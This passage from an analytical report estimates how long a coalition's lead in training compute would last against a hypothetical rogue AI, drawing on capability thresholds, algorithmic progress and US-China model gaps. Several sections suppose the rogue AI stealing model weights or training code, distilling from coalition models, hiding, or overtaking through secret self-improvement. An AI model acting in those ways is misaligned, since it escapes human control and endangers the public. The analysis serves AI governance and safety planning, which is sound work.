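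Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much ability has improved independently of loss. Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and their loss before reinforcement learning. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best public-weight models improved overall. A limit on loss might therefore only halve the speed of progress. The result may not apply to the leading companies' models, whose weights are secret.

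Du and colleagues compared models trained on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture and no reinforcement learning, so their thresholds apply under narrow conditions. If a rogue AI differs from those models in any of these respects, it could acquire an ability at a higher loss than the coalition expected.

### A bend in time is not a threshold in compute

Cotra and Denain place the bend in OpenAI's loss curve in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast. The chart plots loss against date rather than compute, so the bend doesn't show that something new happened inside the models. A developer that suddenly trained much larger models would produce the same bend even if loss fell smoothly with compute.

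gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues for roughly this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it trained a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. It could then use hardware that had built up in the meantime to train several larger models in quick succession. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits the first half of this story, since he sees hardly any improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though nearly three years separate the two models.

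The curve has other weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small sample of its own code, and newer models may have had more code in their training. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it. Ivanov's results are much the same whether loss is measured on code, web pages or other text, which slightly reduces the concern about code.

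According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR wrote on 5 December that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that improvements in this skill could have raised benchmark scores before 2026 while the loss barely moved.

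Even the size of the bend is uncertain. OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published with his reply, also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

A curve against compute looks much smoother than one against dates. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the small AI company Magic, plots the loss of Magic's own models on private code. From about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss, by 0.024, then 0.020, then 0.008 bits per byte of text. The returns diminished, with no sudden fall in loss. Four runs can't rule out a jump on some particular skill, but they show why a curve against dates is poor evidence for a threshold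 in compute.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

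A completion threshold might explain the difference. An incomplete list of suspected flaws is still somewhat useful, while an exploit either works or doesn't, so a moderate improvement in the model could produce a large increase in working exploits. But the difference could also be due to luck or the model's size. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was probably much larger, and an unusually large training run can put a model ahead of a trend without any threshold.

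The jump in general ability is smaller. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scored 161.3. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the difference between them.

Anthropic's models on their own look somewhat different. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of these models' index scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. METR had argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the data. A jump is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope soon after the change, since each new model adds only one point to the chart.

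The choice of test also affected an earlier search for sudden progress. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but an index built from the WeirdML benchmark did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't targeted those conditions in their reinforcement learning. A jump on one test is therefore good evidence of sudden progress on that kind of task, but weak evidence of it on other kinds.

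A jump of seven months' progress is also modest. Epoch AI's index rises by about 16.6 points a year at the frontier, or roughly 10 points in seven months. If hacking ability rose in step with the index, that would be about the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, which is half the gap between the coalition and the rogue AI in the standard example, on a logarithmic scale. The coalition would therefore still be well ahead after a jump this large.

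### Three cases for a ratio of 100 to 1

Suppose a dangerous ability appears when training compute reaches C*. The rogue AI trained its model with compute C, the coalition trained its own with 100·C, and both used equally good methods.

| Where the threshold lies | Rogue AI has the ability | Coalition has the ability | Example with C = 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100·C | no | no | C* = 10^27 |
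| Between C and 100·C | no | yes | C* = 10^25 |
| Below C | yes | yes | C* = 10^23 |

When neither side has crossed the threshold, the coalition's lead gives it no advantage in this ability, though it may be far ahead in others. The coalition is also likely to cross first. Its next training run could produce a model with the dangerous ability, and thieves could copy the model's file. Training a bigger model is therefore useful to the coalition but also risky, especially if the ability appears without warning, as happened with the exam scores that Du and colleagues measured.

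The lead is most valuable when only the coalition has crossed the threshold. The coalition can then study the ability, work out which systems are vulnerable and protect them before the rogue AI can attack. Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos Preview, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A small difference in loss may be enough to give the coalition an ability that the rogue AI lacks. This advantage lasts only while the coalition keeps its weights secure, because a stolen copy would give the rogue AI the ability at once.

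Once both sides have crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability, the rogue AI has that ability however large the coalition's lead. Training a better coalition model, and so raising the compute ratio to 10,000 to 1, would not remove it. The better model might help to detect attacks, win direct contests or repair damage. But if the harm follows as soon as the rogue AI completes the task, and no one can interfere, the coalition's extra ability is of little use.

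The coalition can sometimes raise the amount of training compute a task requires. Suppose breaking into a certain network takes a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, and the rogue AI was trained with 10^24. If the coalition repairs the easier flaws, the same break-in might take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the rogue AI could no longer manage it. This works for tasks that depend on the state of someone's defences, but not for tasks the rogue AI can complete entirely on its own servers.

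Nobody knows where most of these thresholds are. The next table gives the chance of each case for three pairs of models, assuming for illustration that the threshold C* is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 10^22 and 10^30 FLOP.

| Rogue AI's compute | Coalition's compute | Ratio | Neither has it | Only the coalition | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^26 | 100 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
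| 10^24 | 10^28 | 10,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10^22 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same compute ratio but very different risks. The chance that the rogue AI has the ability stays at 25% if the coalition trains a model with a hundred times more compute, but falls to zero if the coalition keeps the rogue AI to a hundredth of its former compute. For threshold abilities, reducing the rogue AI's compute is therefore worth more than increasing the coalition's by the same factor, and we can't tell from the compute ratio alone which of the two has happened.

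C* is rarely as sharp a threshold as the table implies, because chance differences between training runs and differences in method both blur it. The move from GPT-4o to o3 raised ability about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, with almost no change in loss. If a rogue AI learned to train that well while the coalition's methods did not improve, it could cross a threshold a hundred times above its own compute.

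## How long does a compute lead last?

A rogue AI with a hundredth of the coalition's training compute would need about 2.6 years to match the coalition's present model. This assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, and that both sides learn of them at the same time. A rogue AI that had to do its own research would probably need much longer. Either way, the coalition's models would have improved by then.

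### From a ratio to a number of years

Suppose the rogue AI's training budget stays the same, and better methods multiply its effective compute by g every year. After t years it has g^t times the effective compute it started with. It reaches the coalition's present level when g^t equals the compute ratio r, so

lag = ln r / ln g

The table gives the lag in years for several values of each.

| Yearly gain g | Ratio of 10 to 1 | Ratio of 100 to 1 | Ratio of 10,000 to 1 |
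|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Squaring the compute ratio only doubles the lag. If the coalition cut the rogue AI's compute from a hundredth of its own to a ten-thousandth, the coalition would gain another 2.6 years at the sixfold annual rate.

The budget in the formula can be a fixed set of chips or a fixed amount of money per year. A rogue AI that keeps the same chips gains only from better methods. One that spends the same amount every year also benefits from cheaper hardware, which adds a factor of about 1.4 a year and shortens the lag from 2.6 years to 2.2.

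The coalition keeps improving in the meantime. If the ratio stays at 100 and both sides share their methods, the rogue AI remains 2.6 years behind for as long as the trend lasts. If the coalition also trains with four times as much compute each year, its effective compute grows 24-fold annually. It then passed the rogue AI's present level only 1.4 years ago (ln 100 divided by ln 24), but the rogue AI still needs 2.6 years to reach the coalition's present level. A government that asked how long ago its own models were as weak as the rogue AI would therefore underestimate how long the rogue AI will take to match its current models.

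### How fast do methods improve?

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it. Ho and colleagues estimated its rate by writing a model's score on their capability scale as k·ln(C) + b, where C is training compute, k is the slope they had measured on the Llama families (0.168 on average), and b is the quality of the model's methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's improvement in methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

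The result depends heavily on k. If compute adds little to capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain from better methods each year, which lets the rogue AI catch up in 3.3 years. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain, which shortens the lag to 1.5 years. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for the yearly gain runs from a factor of 1, at which the rogue AI never catches up, to a factor of 50, at which it needs 1.2 years.

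An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold gain each year, counting only pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the estimates and puts the gain at tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, the lag for a compute ratio of 100 to 1 would be 2 years, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 6.6 years.

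Some of the spread arises because researchers measure two different things: how much the best models gain from better methods, and catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers catch-up in models from 2023 to 2025. It finds that the necessary compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. Its best guess for the following year is a factor of 20, which would give a lag of 1.5 years.

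That estimate is shaky. The method fits a line at each level of ability, and the yearly gains at different levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic commenting on the full version thought this spread suggested the method is unreliable, though he agreed that catch-up is much faster than threefold a year. Newer models may also look more efficient than they are because developers have tuned them to the benchmarks.

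Followers can catch up quickly because they train on the outputs of stronger models and already know that the goal is possible. A rogue AI with access to the coalition's models and publications might get the same benefit. A rogue AI working alone would not, so the 1.5-year figure underestimates how long it would take to catch up.

### Who reaches a dangerous ability first?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify the photographs in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time, which also helps those with the largest budgets.

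Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, and those methods become six times as efficient each year. A coalition that trains with 10^26 FLOP has the ability now, while a rogue AI that trains with 10^24 gets it 2.6 years later. By then, even if the coalition has bought no more chips, its training run can achieve what would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and it may have gained other abilities that nobody had before.

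The coalition can use those 2.6 years to find and repair vulnerable systems, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, but only once it knows about the ability. Some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after wide release. If the coalition takes a year to notice, it has 1.6 years left.

Preparation also works better in some fields than others. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field, a 2.6-year lag may only delay the harm, unless the coalition uses the time to keep the rogue AI away from laboratories and materials.

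The leader's advantage can also disappear if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has made little practical difference since. As the leader nears a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues think the leader might still be able to defend itself by running more copies of its AI, or faster ones.

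### A gap in loss that widens and then narrows

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea, so the curves don't predict how large the leader's advantage will be. *Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, forecasts its size using the rounded version of Hoffmann's scaling law. The paper compares a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP at the start, with a leader who starts at the same level but spends more each year.

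In the forecast, better hardware increases compute per dollar 1.4-fold each year, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by a further 2.8. Both developers benefit from these gains, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

Spending by the leading companies still grows at about that rate. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums cover all of a company's compute, not only training.

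In the forecast, the gap in loss begins at zero, grows as the leader outspends the small developer, and then shrinks as both approach the floor. It peaks at

t = ln( ln(gh·ga·gi) / ln(gh·ga) ) / (α·ln gi)

where gh, ga and gi are the growth rates for hardware, algorithms and investment, and α is the scaling exponent. With the default numbers, t is about 3.3 years. The small developer's budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the peak comes 3.3 years after any given budget was last enough for a leading model.

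In the standard example, by contrast, the ratio starts at 100 and stays there. The next table compares the two cases for a small developer, or a rogue AI, that starts with 10^20 FLOP. Both sides get the same yearly gains from hardware and algorithms.

| Years | Ratio in the forecast | Gap in loss | Gap with the ratio fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
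| 5 | about 580 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If the compute ratio stays fixed, the gap in loss is largest on the first day and halves about every 3.3 years. A coalition that relied on lower loss alone would therefore do best to act early.

If the compute ratio stays at 100, the small developer remains 3.4 years behind the leader, assuming a 3.9-fold yearly gain. In the forecast, this lag keeps growing even though the gap in loss shrinks. By year 10, the small developer's loss is only 0.09 above the leader's, but it would need another 9.3 years to reach the leader's year-10 level.

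The peak comes earlier, at 2.4 years, with the sixfold rate for algorithms, and later, at nine or ten years, with the smaller exponent from before Hoffmann's work. Gundlach and colleagues also tried exams that require several correct answers in a row and found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on them.

The forecast will probably be less reliable in adversarial settings, where each side looks for situations that its opponent handles badly. Under the contest rule, a coalition that keeps a 100-to-1 compute advantage has the same odds in year 10 as on the first day, even though the gap in loss has fallen by 88%. If the ratio keeps growing, the stronger side might keep pulling away until both sides play almost perfectly.

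Reinforcement learning raises a different doubt. Gundlach and colleagues expect models to converge because they all learn to predict the same human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. But a model trained on its own attempts at tasks, or on text that other models wrote, can acquire skills that aren't in human text. Two such models may not approach the same limit, so their abilities need not converge.

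If the forecast is right, large organisations will be well ahead of everyone else for a period. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before they become widespread. They add that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power.

### Improvements that mainly help large models

The lag formula uses the yearly gain at a fixed budget. Most estimates of that gain come from a period when training budgets were growing fast, so they may be inaccurate if some improvements work better at larger scales.

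In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models of up to 29 million weights. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested that came after the LSTM, an older language model design, made training only about 8 times as efficient.

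The switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's models, stood out because its benefit grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the total efficiency gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the transformer and Hoffmann's advice to train on more text. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years might be 20-fold.

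These totals correspond to about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier and 1.3-fold a year for the small developer. A hundredfold lead would last 6 years at the first rate and 17 years at the second. Scale-dependent improvements therefore lengthen the lag for a rogue AI whose budget doesn't grow.

Measured efficiency can rise just because training budgets grow, even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, halves the compute a transformer needs, whatever its size. If a developer trains ever larger models of this kind, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they remain only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A rogue AI that already uses transformers and can't train larger models gains nothing from that 63% rise.

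The evidence has large gaps. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on data quality and left out reinforcement learning. A rogue AI that trains with 10^24 FLOP also would not count as a small developer in that study, so it would get most of the benefit of the transformer. The lag depends on whether future improvements need still larger runs.

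Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each model with a fairly recent one. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a better one a year later with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the old budget of 10^25, the new methods are worth only 2.5 times as much compute. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 as the yearly gain raises the lag for a compute ratio of 100 to 1 from 3.8 years to 5.0.

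Davidson's example applies the new methods with a third of the compute, whereas the rogue AI has a hundredth of the coalition's compute. Methods the coalition developed for its largest runs could lose much more of their value when scaled down that far. Davidson's argument is about whether one company could keep improving its models without more chips, so it doesn't settle how well a rival with far less compute could use the same methods.

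Better data may be as important as better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from data, partly because developers now filter their text carefully and add text written by models. It is less clear that this kind of progress depends on scale. If it doesn't, a rogue AI that obtained the coalition's data could benefit even with a small budget.

### Could a rogue AI find the improvements itself?

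Research on training methods needs compute too, because people have to test their ideas and some improvements look useless in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers tried it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson's team combined three improvements that do help at small scale and got a gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale.

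This would not stop a rogue AI with 1% of the world's compute from doing research. Josephson considers experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s large enough to reveal many promising ideas, and the AI would have nearly 160,000 H100s. But it could run far fewer of these experiments than the coalition could.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that shows how much this might matter:

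pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. A rogue AI with as much research labour as the coalition but 1% of its experiment compute would progress at about 13% of the coalition's pace. If the coalition's methods improve sixfold a year, the rogue AI's would improve only 1.25-fold, and it would need 20 years to reach the coalition's present level. Since AI labour also runs on chips, the rogue AI might have only 1% of the labour as well, in which case the formula gives more than 250 years.

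Those figures are probably much too long. The formula is a simple model of work inside an AI company, and nobody has checked it on groups that differ a hundredfold in size. A small group can run its most promising experiments first, and a large one wastes some effort on duplication. Even so, a rogue AI working entirely alone would have no reason to expect sixfold gains a year.

AI systems may also be speeding up the coalition's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study inside the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively credits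 AI assistance with about 80% of it. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

If both sides shared the benefit, doubling the pace would halve the lag, from 2.6 years to 1.3. If only the coalition benefited, the rogue AI would take as long as before to reach the coalition's present level, but by then the coalition would be much further ahead. On Tadepalli's account, a rogue AI would struggle to reproduce the acceleration with clever researchers alone.

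The formula for the lag would break down in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. Epoch AI's survey gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. If both sides had those gains, a hundredfold lead would last about five months. If the process began in the coalition's data centres and stayed secret, the rogue AI would fall far behind. The coalition would probably start the process first because it has more chips for research, but if only the rogue AI managed it, it could overtake the coalition.

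### Trade secrets

Leading developers now publish much less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

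If the rogue AI learns each of the coalition's methods d years late, the lag becomes

lag = ln r / ln g + d

A one-year delay extends the lead from 2.6 years to 3.6. Secrecy adds the same amount whatever the compute ratio, so it makes up a larger share of the total when the coalition's lead in chips is small.

Secrets do get out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Companies also learn about each other's methods through gossip and by hiring each other's staff. A rogue AI in hiding would have trouble recruiting people, but it could read whatever is public, and it might steal the rest. Stealing the coalition's training code would reduce d to zero without changing the 2.6 years that come from the difference in compute.

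Access to the coalition's models would shorten the lag further. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several. A fivefold reduction would cut the effective ratio from 100 to 20 and the lag from 2.6 years to 1.7. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

If the rogue AI steals a model's weights, it doesn't need to train the model, though it may not have enough chips to run it well. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall tenfold in about a year, which would let the rogue AI run a model with ten times as many weights. That corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute.

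## What do real compute gaps between developers show?

The best Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months. Where estimates of training compute exist, the trailing models used about a tenth as much as the leading ones, and most scored higher than that gap alone would predict. This comparison is the nearest thing to a real test of the standard example, but it is a mild test because few competing models differ a hundredfold in training compute.

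The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it or train it further. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

### How far behind are the followers?

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Tech Jack Solutions gives the 90% confidence interval as 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points the previous year, so it had widened slightly.

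The lag in months doesn't quite match the gap in points. The closed frontier rises by about 16.6 points a year, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of nearly six months. But the frontier moves in jumps when companies release new models, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

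Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap varies partly because of a change in how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI found that this rate almost doubled in April 2024, so the same gap in scores now amounts to about half as many months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made a more detailed estimate for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. Its preliminary index score was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That placed it between two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

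These figures describe past gaps. For a future one, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, depending on the trend line. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag may reach nine months as American restrictions tighten.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the method. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives most of its weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 found a lag of only about a month and a half. But K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

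K3 did worse still at hacking, scoring 32.2% in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In one of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model must turn a known flaw into a complete working exploit. Other estimates of the lag in hacking are longer than the general one, but not dramatically. In August, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months.

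Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7% in March. A percentage lead is hard to interpret without knowing how well the test can still distinguish between strong models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era.

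These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's loss curve includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A coalition that included Anthropic could use such a model, so its real lead would be larger than the published lags.

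### Does the compute ratio explain the gap?

Epoch AI lists training compute for some of the models it scores, so we can check the scores against a simple prediction. The prediction starts from GPT-5, which has a score of 150 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It subtracts 9 points for every tenfold reduction in compute, which is the slope that Ho and colleagues measured. A sixfold yearly gain from better methods is worth 7 points a year at the same slope, so the predicted score is slightly higher for models released after GPT-5 and slightly lower for earlier ones.

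| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 157 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 140 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 141 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.AI | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 142 | 145 |
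| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 144 | 148 |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, two days before it released GPT-5. The two models differ about 13-fold in compute, and the prediction is only a point off. One pair can't confirm the slope, particularly since OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away.

The four Chinese models beat their predictions by an average of 4.6 points, as if they had used about three times as much compute. Two other Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about what the formula predicts. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, and if the true number were a third as large, the four models' average lead over their predictions would disappear. But OpenAI's open-weight model would then fall about 3 points short of its prediction, so the Chinese developers would still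 have got more out of a similar amount of compute than OpenAI did.

Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 are the closest real pair to the standard example. Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute, but Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later, scored slightly higher. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative. Grok 4 also scored below GPT-5, which used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, so the pair is better evidence that xAI used its compute inefficiently than that an 86-fold lead is worth nothing, though a coalition could also use its compute inefficiently.

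Total compute gives a similar result. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If training compute were split the same way, the American lead of 7 to 1 would be worth 7.7 points, or a little under six months of progress at the frontier. That is close to the observed lag, but the match may be a coincidence, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and both countries use many chips for purposes other than training.

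By the same arithmetic, a lead of 100 to 1 would be worth about 13 months. This assumes that the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's, which may be roughly true of Chinese developers. A rogue AI with a fixed budget would need the 2.6 years given by the lag formula.

### How followers catch up

Chinese models' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American models' scores since the autumn of 2025. According to scaling01, one possible reason is that the leaders have already shown followers which direction to take. Published methods and hiring also help followers catch up, although none of these estimates isolates their effect.

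Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, has attracted more attention. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

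In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 10^19 FLOP, or six and a half hours on one H100.

Distillation transfers only selected skills from the stronger model. People also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much. The surplus of 4.6 points doesn't show who is right, because all of these causes would raise the score of a model with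 little compute.

Some of the surplus may come from tuning models to well-known benchmarks. Kimi K3's lag is very short on popular coding tests and long on hacking and research mathematics. Such tuning could explain that pattern, but so could a developer that cares more about selling coding tools. Still, a lag measured on popular benchmarks probably understates the gap on tasks that nobody has trained for.

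### Moonshot's shortage of chips

Chinese developers' efforts to get more chips suggest that methods and distillation can't fully replace compute. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 within days of announcing it. Moonshot then sought more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for K4, a planned successor that would be significantly larger, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). Even K3 may owe less to using compute efficiently than it seems, given allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted abilities from American models and used export-controlled chips to develop it, which are described in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

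Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced computing power in foreign data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

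A longer interval between releases increases a developer's average lag, even if each new model is equally far behind the frontier at release. Suppose a Moonshot model is three months behind on the day of its release. If Moonshot releases a new model every six months, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine.

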